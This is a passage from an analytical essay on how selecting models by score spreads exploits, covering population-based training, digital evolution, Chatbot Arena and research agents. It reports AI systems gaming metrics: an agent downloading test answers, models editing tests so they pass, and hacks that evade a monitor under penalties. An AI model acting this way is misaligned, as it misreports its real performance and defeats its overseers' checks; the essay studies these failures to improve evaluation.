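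Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning*, say that the agents solved the task in an "exploitative manner". One of the researchers writes in *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, on Interconnects, that DeepMind's list of specification gaming examples includes the case. Cartwheeling counts as an exploit only if the developers wanted the robot to run rather than just move fast, but the speeds that crashed the simulator were clearly unintended.

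There is some evidence that copying helped the cartwheel spread. Zhang and colleagues stopped plotting PBT's learning curves once a third of the members had crashed the simulator, which means that many members had become extremely fast. They suggest that the copy step may have contributed to the high scores by passing on good trajectories. In most of their PBT experiments, members copied the leader's training data along with its weights and settings. When members didn't copy the data, the top five members' average reward was 25% lower if PBT tuned the planner's settings and 75% lower if it tuned the settings for training the model. But copying the data may help members learn any behaviour, and Zhang and colleagues don't trace the cartwheelers' ancestry, so several members may have discovered the cartwheel independently. When they tuned all the settings together, random search, which copies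 nothing, outscored PBT on HalfCheetah.

In one variant from the same experiments, copying worked against the exploit. This variant, PBT with backtracking, also let weak members copy saved versions of agents that had done well earlier in training. When it tuned the planner's settings, it never produced a cartwheeling population. An agent has to fall over before it can learn to roll, and falling lowers its reward at first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the variant replaced the falling agents with better runners before they could learn to cartwheel. The variant's whole population reliably learned to run fast, and most agents scored about 10,000. With ordinary PBT, a few agents learned to roll and scored far more.

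No published experiment appears to have followed an exploit from one PBT member to its descendants while measuring intended performance separately. The seven-round takeover follows from the copying rule and the assumptions above, but how often it happens in practice is unknown.

### PBT with language models

Developers have begun to use PBT for the kind of reinforcement learning in which language models learn to hack tests. In *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models*, Xu, Petrenko and colleagues (2026) trained populations of eight models on puzzles, on a mixture of maths, science and programming tasks, and on two sets of tasks that require using software. On all four benchmarks, PBT achieved higher average validation and test results than eight separate runs with the same amount of computing. When the initial settings were poor, PBT also kept improving on the puzzles, whereas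 the separate runs lost their early gains.

Copying is rarer in this version because validation scores are noisy and frequent copying reduces diversity. The puzzle benchmark had 229 validation problems, so a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3.3 percentage points. A model copies another only if it is in the bottom quarter and trails the best model by more than a set margin. It may instead copy an earlier saved version that scored at least as well as the current leader.

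These rules prevent many copies based on small, lucky leads, but an exploit that adds 15 points, like the one in run D, would easily exceed a margin meant to filter out noise. Using separate problems for testing, as Xu and colleagues do, might not reveal it either. If the same kind of automatic check grades the training, validation and test problems, an exploit that fools the check can raise all three scores. PBT would then outperform separate runs on new problems, just as it would if the models had really improved.

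## What exploits in digital evolution do and do not show

PBT is related to evolutionary algorithms, which have produced some of the best-known examples of metric gaming. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, such as computer programs or simulated bodies. In each generation, it scores the candidates with a fitness function, copies high scorers more often than low scorers, and makes small random changes to the copies. Many of these algorithms never compute a gradient (the direction in which small changes would raise a candidate's score), so whatever evolves comes from random variation and selection alone.

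*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* collects 32 stories from researchers who work with digital evolution. In many of the stories, candidates scored well without doing what the researchers wanted.

### Falling creatures and deleted files

In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures made of connected blocks that could walk. He scored each creature by its average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. Tall, rigid bodies evolved that turned their height into speed by falling over, and some somersaulted to keep moving. Sims fixed the test by letting each body settle before scoring began.

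Peter Krcah later tried to breed creatures that jump. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. This produced creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm, but occasionally a tall tower that scored well without moving. Krcah then changed the score to how high the creature's initially lowest block rose above the ground. Some creatures now scored nearly ten times as well. They had a few large blocks on top of a long, thin pole. Instead of jumping, they kicked off with the foot of the pole, toppled head first and swung the foot into the air. A researcher who chose one of them over a 7 cm jumper because of its score would have made intended performance worse. The collection reports no further fix to the score.

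GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving new versions, usually scoring each version by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs tried it on a sorting program, using tests that checked whether the output was in order. A version evolved that always returned an empty list, which contains nothing out of order. In other experiments, the score measured how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, after which it and all its peers received perfect scores. In another project, researchers limited how much processor time a program could use, and programs evolved that slept forever. The researchers eventually stopped these exploits by changing the score or forbidding certain actions, and GenProg went on to produce properly repaired programs.

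Deleting the files was an unusual exploit because it raised every candidate's score. Once the files were gone, the program that had deleted them had no advantage over the others, so selection did not favour it. The formulas for best-of-n selection assume that each run's score depends only on that run. If several runs shared files or a test server, one run could break the test for all of them, and the developer would then learn nothing from an honest run's perfect score.

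In 1997, Robert Feldt evolved software to bring aircraft to a quick but smooth stop on an aircraft carrier. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, the cable and the pilot. Nearly perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers, which made Feldt suspect the simulator. The solutions produced a force too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero and the simulator recorded no stress in a landing that would have destroyed a real aircraft. The collection doesn't mention a repair, but Feldt later proposed using evolution to find software faults.

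Simulated bodies can benefit from similar faults. Sims's first simulator became inaccurate during fast movement, and swimmers evolved to gain speed from these errors by twitching small body parts. In later work by Nick Cheney's team, the simulator took longer time steps for creatures with fewer cells. The creatures that evolved had only a few cells. They sank slightly into the ground between steps, and the force pushing them back out made them vibrate forwards. The team raised the minimum size, shortened the time steps and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

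The table gives five more cases.

| Task | Score | What evolved | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design a lens system | Optical quality under a formal specification | A design twice as good as earlier ones, with one lens over 20 metres thick | None reported |
| Find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms | Energy in a physics model | All the atoms at the same point | Physicists patched the model, but the next result broke another physical law |
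| Infer underground rock layers from echoes | How well the waves align | Chaotic piles of rock that an expert rejected | None reported |
| Learn which objects are poisonous | Eating food and avoiding poison | Networks that ate every second object, because food and poison alternated | Random order |
| Win at five-in-a-row on an unlimited board | Games won | Moves so far away that opposing programs ran out of memory | None reported |

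Krcah's creatures and the carbon atoms show that repairing a score can lead to another exploit. A developer who fixes a test and selects again has started a new search, and can't assume that the new top-scoring runs are free of exploits.

### A test that organisms evolved to pass

Some digital evolution systems have no fitness function. Small programs copy themselves, and those that copy fastest become more common. Charles Ofria used one such system to study how programs cope with frequent mutations, and wanted to keep them from evolving to copy faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and deleted the mutant if it copied faster than its parent.

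Copying speeds stayed level at first and then began to rise. The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received them. Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the normal environment. This helped, but organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying speed along each lineage and removing any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors.

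These organisms behaved differently under test without anticipating anything. Only mutants that happened to look slow in the test survived. Because the system tested organisms only when they mutated, a mutant that passed once by luck could produce exact copies that were never tested. Requiring mutants to pass five independent tests would have cut a 50% chance of passing to about 3%, although organisms that performed the tasks less often might then have evolved.

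In the earlier example of a misalignment test, the developer discards models that fail and trains new ones from scratch, so the test doesn't influence what the next model learns. In Ofria's system, the survivors reproduced and the test screened their mutated offspring, so the population gradually evolved to pass it. A safety test would shape the models in the same way if a developer used it as the selection score in PBT.

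### Selection that repeats

Most of the stories concern selection inside a single run. An entire evolutionary run, often with thousands of candidates over many generations, corresponds to one training run of a language model. Selection among the candidates plays the role that weight updates play in reinforcement learning. The stories are therefore closer to evidence about how training produces exploits than to evidence about choosing among finished models.

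Repeated selection is much stronger than selecting once. Keeping the best of ten finished runs can make an exploit at most ten times as common. Suppose instead that an algorithm copies candidates in proportion to their scores, and that one candidate in 1,000 uses an exploit to score ten times as much as the rest. Without chance or mutation, the exploit's share would grow to 1%, 9%, 50% and 91% over four generations. If the exploit raised a candidate's score by only 10%, it would still reach half the population in about 73 generations.

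Mutation between rounds can also improve the exploit. A slightly taller creature falls a little further and leaves more copies, some of which are taller still. Choosing once among finished runs can't improve a half-formed exploit this way. Digital evolution shows that selection can build a complicated strategy if it alternates with variation for long enough. This doesn't refute the earlier objection that selection among a few runs is too weak to build one.

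A complicated behaviour can evolve through steps that temporarily lower fitness. Richard Lenski's team studied whether digital organisms would evolve a function for checking that two numbers are equal. It evolved in about half of the repeated populations, and in two cases a mutation along the way halved the organism's fitness. The researchers rewarded this function, but an exploit that requires a temporary loss could presumably evolve in the same way. Selection that quickly removes weak candidates would make this less likely, as in the PBT variant that replaced falling cheetahs before they learned to cartwheel.

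Repeated selection can favour traits that don't affect the score. For example, evolved programs often accumulate code that does nothing. Random mutations to such a program mostly change that code, so its offspring are more likely to keep its score. Best-of-n selection doesn't have this effect, because the winning run isn't mutated further.

### Three runs of Q\*bert

The Q\*bert experiment lets us compare results between runs as well as within one. Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained their three networks for the equivalent of five hours each, and the top one got the highest score by exploiting the bug that makes the platforms blink.

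Each generation in a run consisted of 798 slightly altered copies of the current network, each scored on one game. The algorithm then moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. The weights depend only on rank, so a copy that won by a million points would count no more than one that won by a single point. By the published formula, the best copy gets 8.2% of the total weight and the fiftieth gets 0.02%. In an interview quoted in Alphr's *AI learns to cheat at Q\*bert*, the researchers guessed that one copy ran into the bug and received the largest weight, which slowly moved the network to where more copies ran into it. If copies that had found the bug took the top ten places, they would have about half the total weight.

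After the equivalent of one hour, none of the three runs was using the bug yet, since they averaged between 5,850 and 8,000 points and each scored the same in every evaluation game. The bug also did not appear in three five-hour runs with a version of OpenAI's algorithm, the best of which averaged 12,775 points. The researchers told their interviewers that the bug might require moves that seem wasteful at first, in which case standard reinforcement learning would be very unlikely to find it. An exploit's appearance in an evolutionary run is therefore weak evidence that gradient training would find it too.

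Ranking the runs by median score instead of average score would almost certainly have selected a different run. The bug appeared in only 8 of the top run's 30 games, so its median came from the games without the bug, and those seem to have scored poorly. If the eight games with the bug all scored about the same, the published mean and standard deviation imply that they scored about 981,000 and the other 22 averaged about 2,100. If the scores with the bug had a standard deviation of 100,000, the other games averaged about 4,000. Both estimates are below 5,137, the average of the lowest-ranked run, so in either case the top run was the worst of the three when the bug didn't appear. The second run's scores had a standard deviation of only about 6 points, so its median must have been close to its average of 16,673.

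The second run may not have been legitimate play either. Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe another trick, in which the agent lures an enemy into jumping off the platform with it and scores points for the kill. In their preprint, they explain that the agent loses a life but earns enough points to win it back, which would be an odd but legal way to play. In the conference version, they instead attribute the trick to a known bug in which the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life.

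Neither version identifies the run that used this trick. The second run's regular scores could come from an agent that repeats a fixed loop or from one that follows a fixed route through the game. The trick may not have come from any of these three runs, since the researchers also trained networks with five other settings for how many copies to average. Ranking by median would have avoided the million-point bug but might still have chosen a run that used another bug.

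These runs are also weak evidence of how often exploits occur. An exploit in one of three runs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 91% for the rate. Q\*bert was only one of eight games in the experiment, and it attracted attention because of the bug.

### High scores that were real

Feldt was right to distrust a nearly perfect score, but a suspicious result can also be legitimate. Babak Hodjat tested an evolutionary system on the multiplexer problem, in which a program must pass on the correct one of several input signals. The evolved solution seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters expected to find a fault in the scoring, so they tested the solution on every possible case. It passed them all, which ruled out a gap between its score and its performance on the task. It needed so few rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them, which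 made some explicit conditions unnecessary.

Other surprises are harder to classify. In one experiment, digital organisms earned rewards for following a trail of nutrients and lost points for stepping off it. They couldn't sense where the trail ended, so the researchers expected even the best organism to take one step too many. In one run, however, an organism evolved to count its steps, stopped exactly at the end and got a perfect score. The collection treats this as a valid solution, which it is if the task is to follow that particular trail. But an organism using a fixed count would presumably stop too early on a longer trail. If the researchers had wanted organisms that could follow any trail, the count would be closer to hard-coding the visible answers.

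Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit that distinguished two signals of different frequencies perfectly, but only at the temperature of the lab and on the chip used for evolution. It also got worse when Thompson disabled parts that weren't connected to the main circuit. The circuit was a success for someone who needed only that chip to work in that room, but its score was badly misleading for someone who wanted a design to manufacture.

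Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved two-wheeled robots to drive towards a light. The textbook solution is to steer with small corrections to the left and right, but many of their robots reached the light by spinning in tightening or widening curves. Watson and Ficici found that an extremely large part of the space of possible settings produces spinning, while only a tiny part has the delicate balance that the textbook solution needs.

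A strategy's share of that space can therefore affect which strategy wins, even if the score doesn't favour it. Suppose that runs end in spinning 100 times as often as in the textbook solution, and that both have the same distribution of scores. Spinning would account for about 99% of the winners, whether the developer trained one run or kept the best of ten. Someone who saw only the winners might wrongly conclude that the score favoured spinning. Likewise, if most winning runs use the same exploit, it may score higher than honest behaviour, or it may just be easier to reach. Comparing the winners with the rejected runs would help to separate the two explanations.

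We can't tell them apart by looking at the robots alone, because spinning also had real advantages. It worked at higher speeds, coped better with differences between robots and was less likely to leave a robot stuck in a corner.

### Why the stories give no rate

The collection's organisers asked for stories on mailing lists, received 90 and chose the 32 they considered best. Nobody knows how many experiments the 90 came from. If there were 1,000, about 9% produced a submitted story, and if there were 100,000, about 0.09% did. Many of the stories don't involve exploits. Only 11 of the collection's 27 story headings are in the groups on badly specified scores and on software or hardware bugs. The rest cover solutions that exceeded expectations or resembled something in biology.

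*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* concludes that surprise is common in this field. Its stories come from over 50 researchers working on very different tasks, which shows that exploits aren't limited to one laboratory, simulator or algorithm. But the stories can't show how common exploits are without a count of the experiments in which nothing surprising happened. The paper suggests surveying researchers about how often their results surprise them.

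Published experiments have the opposite bias. Researchers usually fix a bug, run the experiment again and report only the final version, which leaves exploits out of the literature. Even when successes and exploits are both published, they may appear separately. Sims's *Evolved Virtual Creatures* presents successful creatures from many independent simulations in one video and the cheats in a reel of outtakes, with no count of either. liorfuks's *meta_pop* reproduces notes to the Q\*bert code that label the video of all the games "Cherry picked solutions".

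The stories therefore show that selection can find exploits and spread them through a population without a gradient or intent. They don't show what share of runs would end up using an exploit, which is p in the earlier formulas, or how those runs would score against honest ones. Lenski's team could report that the equality function evolved in about half of its populations because it repeated the experiment many times and counted the failures too. Estimating p for an exploit would require the same kind of count, along with a separate measure of intended performance for every run.

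## Choosing among many models by benchmark score

Outside controlled experiments, developers often choose among many models by a benchmark score. A company may test several versions of a chatbot on a public leaderboard and release one of them. An AI agent doing machine-learning research may train many models and submit the one with the best validation score. In both cases the winner's score tends to be too high, but that alone doesn't show that the winner games the metric.

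### Three reasons a winner's score can be too high

The top-scoring model may have been lucky, because any test has a limited number of questions or votes. It may suit the style of the test, for example by writing the kind of answer judges like. Or it may exploit the grader. Two more measurements help distinguish these causes.

| Cause | New questions of the same kind, same grader | Independent measure of the task |
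|---|---|---|
| Luck on a finite test | The excess disappears | The excess disappears |
| Fit to the test's style | The excess remains | Most of the excess disappears |
| Exploit of the grader | The excess usually remains | The excess disappears |

Telling a good fit from an exploit usually requires reading what the model did. Stored answers to particular questions are an exploit, but they fail on new questions, so the result can look like bad luck.

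### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks language models by public vote. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a language model with a 50-point lead over another wins about 57% of the time.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies tested many private variants on LMArena's site and published only the score of the one they preferred. Before releasing Llama 4, Meta tested 27 private variants on the main leaderboard and another 16 on the leaderboard for vision models. Private testing is common on the site. LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* counts over 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

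Singh and colleagues couldn't see the private variants' scores, so they simulated the effect. They drew variants from a distribution with an average score of 1200 and recorded the highest score. The paper reports both a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants and a gain of about 100 points from 10. If the scores are normally distributed, these gains imply standard deviations of about 27 and 65 points, so they can't both come from the same simulation. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the spread was arbitrary and that the simulation therefore isn't evidence about the real leaderboard. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

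A rough calculation of the effect of luck alone gives a figure close to LMArena's. With 3,000 votes against equally strong opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 points, so the best of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. With 1,000 votes each, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 identical models would score about 22 points too high. If the 27 models also differed in true score by a standard deviation of 11 points, the winner would lead the average by about 31 points, and half of that lead would be real. LMArena is therefore right that private testing can help a company find the model that voters like best, but the published score would still be too high.

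Singh and colleagues also tested real models. They submitted the same 8-billion-parameter model twice under different names, and it scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked in between. This difference was due to luck, since the two models were identical. Based on the published error margins, luck would produce a difference at least that large about 27% of the time. Two variants of a 32-billion-parameter model scored 1059 and 1097. Luck would produce a difference that large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably did prefer the higher-scoring variant. The votes don't show whether that variant was also better at anything else.

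Fresh votes remove the part of the lead that is due to luck. If a winner's score is 22 points too high after 1,000 votes, adding 2,000 new votes to the old ones would reduce the expected excess to about 7 points, and counting only the new votes would reduce it to zero. In its reply, LMArena promised that if more than ten models had been tested in parallel before release, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. The current rules, in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, date from April 2026 and have no ten-model threshold. Any model that a company tested anonymously and then released has a preliminary score until it has enough fresh votes.

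Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many a company could test at once, perhaps to three. Arena's current rules require neither. Any company may test several variants, as far as capacity allows, and only that company sees the results. Outsiders therefore still can't tell how many variants a winner beat or how much their scores varied.

Collecting new votes wouldn't correct for a model that suits voters' taste, since new voters might like it just as much. Willison (2025) quoted a statement from the leaderboard's operators that Meta should have made clearer that its experimental Llama 4 Maverick entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". For models that companies first release on Arena itself, the current rules require written confirmation that the tested model is identical to the one the company will release.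 This prevents a company from earning a score with one model and releasing another, but the company can still choose the model with the most popular style.

There is some evidence that training can improve results on Arena-style questions without improving much else. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and a language model as judge, so LMArena is right that the result doesn't measure the gain on the live leaderboard, but it shows that a model can fit one type of test. If a company's variants differ in how well they fit the Arena, choosing by Arena score will favour the ones that fit it best.

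### Research agents that submit their best attempt

MLE-bench tests AI agents on past machine-learning competitions from Kaggle. An agent writes a program that trains a model, checks the model on validation data, and revises the program or starts another. When time runs out, the agent submits the model with the best validation score. The benchmark scores that model on separate test data and awards a medal if it would have ranked high enough among the human competitors.

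*AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the final choice matters on 22 of these competitions. Choosing the candidate with the best test score instead of the best validation score would have raised the medal rate, the share of attempts that won a medal, by 9 to 13 percentage points. That is a large difference, since the best agent's medal rate was about 47%.

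However, it overstates the harm from choosing by validation score, because the test score contains luck too. If the validation and test sets were equally noisy and their errors were independent, choosing by either score would give equally good models on average. The model chosen by test score would still have the higher test score, because choosing that way favors models that were lucky on that test. Measuring the real loss would require comparing the two choices on a third set of data. The same problem also affects the paper's finding that taking the best test score among the top three candidates by validation score adds about 10 points.

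Over 24 hours, the validation results of an agent called AIDE kept improving, while its test results levelled off and then fell slightly. In longer experiments, one of the researchers' own agents began to decline after about 50 hours. Another agent's medal rate peaked at about 53% and then fell while its validation results kept rising. Independent normal errors alone wouldn't cause such a decline. Toledo and colleagues attributed it to overfitting, meaning that the agents had adapted to the specific validation data.

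Many of the same researchers later reached a different conclusion in *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026). They suspected that the problem was how the agents measured their validation scores. In the earlier setup, agents split the data themselves, ran their own evaluation code and reported the result. The new system fixes the split in advance. Agents train on 80% of the labelled data, a separate program scores each candidate on a hidden 10% to guide the search, and scores on the remaining 10% determine which candidate is submitted.

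The table shows the average percentile rank on 30 competitions, where 100 would mean first place in every one. In the last row, agents wrote each solution from scratch and the system kept the best, which is close to best-of-n selection.

| How the system searched and scored | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised earlier solutions, agents reported their own scores | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
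| Revised earlier solutions, hidden and fixed evaluation | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Independent solutions, hidden and fixed evaluation | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

With hidden evaluation, searching for longer kept helping, though much less when the solutions were independent. The advantage of hidden evaluation was 16.5 points after three hours and 19.7 after 72, so most of it didn't depend on a long search. Choosing the final candidate by the score that guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it by its score on the unused 10% of the data. If the agents had been adapting to the search data, choosing by the unused data should have worked clearly better.

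Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that noisy evaluation caused the earlier decline. Their evidence against overfitting to the search data is good, but "noise" here includes both lucky splits of the data and faulty evaluation code, which in some cases gave a perfect validation score whatever the data. A candidate with that fault outranks every correctly scored candidate, just as an exploit run would, even if the agent wrote the faulty code by accident. The new system fixed the split, hid the labels and took scoring away from the agents all at once, so the comparison doesn't show how much each change contributed to the improvement.

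### How hard a system searches

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (Akhbari, 2026) uses the term "overfitting tax" for the penalty of choosing by an imperfect score, which tends to grow as a research system ranks more attempts. In an evolutionary search, attempts add up across generations, so a system that keeps ten candidates in each of 50 generations has had about 500 chances to find an overrated one.

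The best score may also have been chosen from more runs than were reported. Akhbari describes research agents that privately ran a method with many seeds and shared only the best result. Anyone who saw one score per method would underestimate how much selection had taken place.

But the number of attempts doesn't determine the size of the gap. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent used results from six models to develop 34 methods for predicting a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from its results on 32 of them. Validation error fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01, while error on a held-out seventh model went from 3.90 to 4.00. The gap widened because the search fitted the six models almost perfectly without improving predictions for the seventh. With only one held-out model, the small increase in error is weak evidence that predictions got worse.

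*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) found almost the opposite with far more attempts. Agents trained models on eight datasets, including images, text and census data, for up to several hundred rounds per dataset. Validation and held-out results stayed close throughout.

The amount of validation data probably explains much of the difference. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation examples for every dataset. At 90% accuracy, a score on 5,000 examples has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points, so even the best of 300 equally good models with independent errors would score only about 1.2 points too high. With six models, a search can fit chance patterns in the data much more easily.

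Bertran and colleagues also use a general bound on this kind of luck. Suppose a search can end in at most N different models, and someone fixes this list before seeing the m validation examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate of every model on the list differs from its long-run error rate by at most

√(ln(2N/δ) / (2m)).

For best-of-n selection among finished runs, N is the number of runs. With ten runs, 500 problems and δ at 5%, the limit is 7.7 percentage points, and with 100 runs it is 9.1. If the winner's pass rate fell by 20 points on a large set of new problems of the same kind, luck would be very unlikely to explain the drop. The developer should then check whether the test problems had influenced training.

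The bound is looser when an agent uses earlier scores to decide what to try next, because the search can then end in many more ways. Bertran and colleagues reduced the number of possible outcomes by telling the agent only whether each new model beat the previous best. With 50 attempts and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of yes-or-no answers, but with 5,000 examples the bound is only 4.7 points. The agents did at least as well on held-out data with this feedback as with full scores.

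### Gaps that appear and exploits that leave none

The same agents overfitted badly when Bertran and colleagues encouraged it by giving them the validation examples and telling them to maximise validation performance at all costs. For some tasks, the researchers also made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. The agents often trained on the validation examples. In 38 of 102 saved models, the validation result was more than 10% better, in relative terms, than the held-out result.

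To detect this, the researchers had a second agent try to reproduce each result without seeing the validation data, using only the training data and a description of at most 128 tokens (words or parts of words). A description that short can usually convey a good training method, but not knowledge of thousands of validation examples. The second agent matched none of the 38 overfitted models and failed to match 6 of the other 64.

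This test detects gains that depend on particular validation examples. It wouldn't detect an exploit that is easy to describe and works on any example. For example, the judge described earlier accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems. "Answer with an opening brace" fits easily into 128 tokens, and the second agent would get the same high score. The bound has the same limitation because it compares the score on one set of examples with the same metric's score on others, not with intended performance.

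Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran their system on AIRS-Bench, a set of 20 research tasks, and it beat the best published result on 11. They then read the code behind those results and found that six were clean and five raised concerns. They found a serious exploit on a set of questions about financial reports, where the agent had downloaded the correct answers and built a table matching them to the test questions. It scored 100%, against a previous best of 78%. On another task, the agent had trained on data that turned out to be the test set. The other three cases were less clear-cut. In one, the agent used an existing model that had probably seen the test problems in training, and in two it used models already trained on very similar tasks.

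Comparing validation and test scores wouldn't have exposed the table of answers, because the table raised the test score itself. Akhbari describes a related case where research agents found shortcuts in a dataset, such as giving the most common answer to maths questions. These shortcuts also worked on the held-out data, so the agents' scores stayed high there even though the underlying method was no better.

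## Selection rules that keep fewer exploit runs

Running more tests with the same grader won't reveal an exploit that fools that grader every time. A developer can reduce the risk of keeping an exploit run by adding an independent check, changing the score, training fewer runs or choosing something other than the top run. Each option can lower honest performance, and each fails against some exploits. Unless stated otherwise, the percentages below are for a case in which 5% of runs are exploit runs and these rank above every honest run.

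### Discarding flagged runs

Suppose a developer has a check that doesn't rely on the selection score, such as a language model that reads each run's programs. The developer discards every run that the check flags and keeps the best-scoring survivor. If the check catches a share c of exploit runs and misses the others independently, each run has a probability p(1 − c) of being an exploit run that gets through. One such run is enough to win, so the chance of keeping an exploit run is

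P = 1 − (1 − p(1 − c))^n.

If the check catches 90% of exploit runs, the chance that at least one gets through is 5% for 10 runs, 22% for 50 and 39% for 100. Without the check, it would be 40%, 92% and 99%. The check has the same effect as making exploit runs ten times rarer, so one can still get through if the pool is large enough.

Robots that choose among possible actions show a similar pattern. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a control model propose several short movements and a deliberately inaccurate simulator predict the result of each. One rule discarded every movement that the simulator predicted would be unsafe, then took the best of the rest. When the number of candidates increased from five to 75, the number of decisions in which the chosen movement was actually unsafe rose from 95 to 161. Some of this increase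 may come from 268 decisions that were left out of the five-candidate count because no candidate looked safe. But with two other simulator errors, the number of decisions counted hardly changed, and unsafe choices still rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

The formula assumes that the check's misses are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance that all exploit runs share an exploit the check can't detect, and that otherwise the check catches every exploit run. It still catches 90% of exploit runs on average, and the chance of keeping one from a pool of 100 falls from 39% to about 10%. But if the runs do share such an exploit, the check gives no protection, and the developer can't tell this from its results.

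False alarms don't change P under these assumptions, but they do lower the winner's expected V (its intended performance relative to the average run). If the check wrongly flags 20% of honest runs, a pool of ten shrinks to about eight. In the earlier model with independent normal errors of equal spread, this reduces the winner's expected V from 1.09 to about 1.0. The drop is larger if the check tends to flag the best honest runs because their solutions look unusual.

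Developers can lose much more training progress if they also use a check to decide when to stop training. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) fine-tuned 12 models on medical data and looked for the last saved version of each that passed an alignment test. One model had no such version. For the other 11, the chosen version had achieved an average of only 38.6% of the total reduction in training loss. Lower loss on that data doesn't necessarily mean better performance, but a developer who wanted the models to learn the data would have given up most of the progress.

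### A check that sees one kind of hack

In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) show what can happen when a check misses some kinds of hacks. They trained Qwen3-8B on the number puzzles from Countdown-Code, where the model can edit both the puzzle and its test. It can replace the test with one that always passes, remove the rule that each number must be used once, or substitute an easier puzzle. Their monitor catches every hack that replaces the test, but none of the other two kinds.

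With no countermeasure, the model replaced the test in most attempts. When the researchers penalised flagged attempts, it stopped replacing the test but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference.

They then asked which run a developer would choose using only the visible measures. The pool contained several training methods, with three seeds for each baseline. They ranked the runs by

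training reward − 2 × (rate of hacks the monitor can detect).

Among runs that didn't use the paper's own method, the winner was trained with the penalty and hacked in 28% of attempts. Penalised runs had almost no detectable hacks, so the second term hardly affected them, while undetected hacks still raised their reward. The winner's 28% is close to the 26% average for penalised runs, so the harm came mainly from choosing that method rather than from choosing among its seeds. Ward and colleagues picked a setting in which penalties were known to fail in this way, and they don't estimate how common such settings are.

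The proposed method, GRAFT, uses the monitor without changing the reward. It adds two groups of new neurons to the model. Attempts that the monitor flags update only one group, and all other attempts update both. After training, the researchers delete the group that learned from the flagged attempts. Since the model gains no reward by evading the monitor, training doesn't favour evasion.

Across eight seeds, GRAFT models hacked in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% for the model before reinforcement learning. Their task performance rose from 60.2% to 79.2%. GRAFT therefore reduces the number of exploit runs in the pool, which no selection rule can do. But in experiments with a much smaller model, GRAFT often did worse on the intended task than a penalty did. It can also fail when the hacks the monitor detects don't resemble the ones it misses. In one toy task, the hacking rate was about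 60% when the detectable and undetectable hacks were swapped.

### Choosing with a check or training against it

The penalised runs illustrate the argument in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* that developers should use a check to choose among models instead of training on it. The post compares this to looking for someone who speaks French. If you ask strangers to translate a sentence, the first who succeeds probably speaks French, unless you first advertised a large prize for translating it, because then people who don't speak French will look up the answer.

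*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* expresses the comparison in terms of odds:

odds of alignment after passing = [P(pass if aligned) / P(pass if misaligned)] × odds before the test.

In the example from the first section, 10% of models are aligned and aligned models are nine times as likely to pass the test, so half of the models that pass are aligned. Training on the test changes both the share of aligned models and how much more likely they are to pass. If every model learns to pass, the test becomes useless. But if training also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer is better off than with selection alone, which gives 50%. The argument for selection therefore depends on training reducing the test's value by more than it improves the models.

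The evidence on penalising suspected hacks is mixed. In *hacktrace*, the penalty produced far better models on average, even though seed 7 evaded it. In the experiment by Ward and colleagues, the penalty lowered the total hacking rate but left the monitor unable to detect the remaining hacks. Selection alone would probably not have worked there either, because it requires at least one good run in the pool. Hacking was the usual outcome, and two of the three runs without a countermeasure collapsed.

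Selection also uses more training runs. In the example, 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six runs on average to get one that does. Someone who can afford only one run can't use the check to choose among runs. The first post's author concedes that a weak check may not help much. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Several independent checks can be much stronger. With the original figures, passing two such tests would raise the chance of alignment from 50% to 90%.

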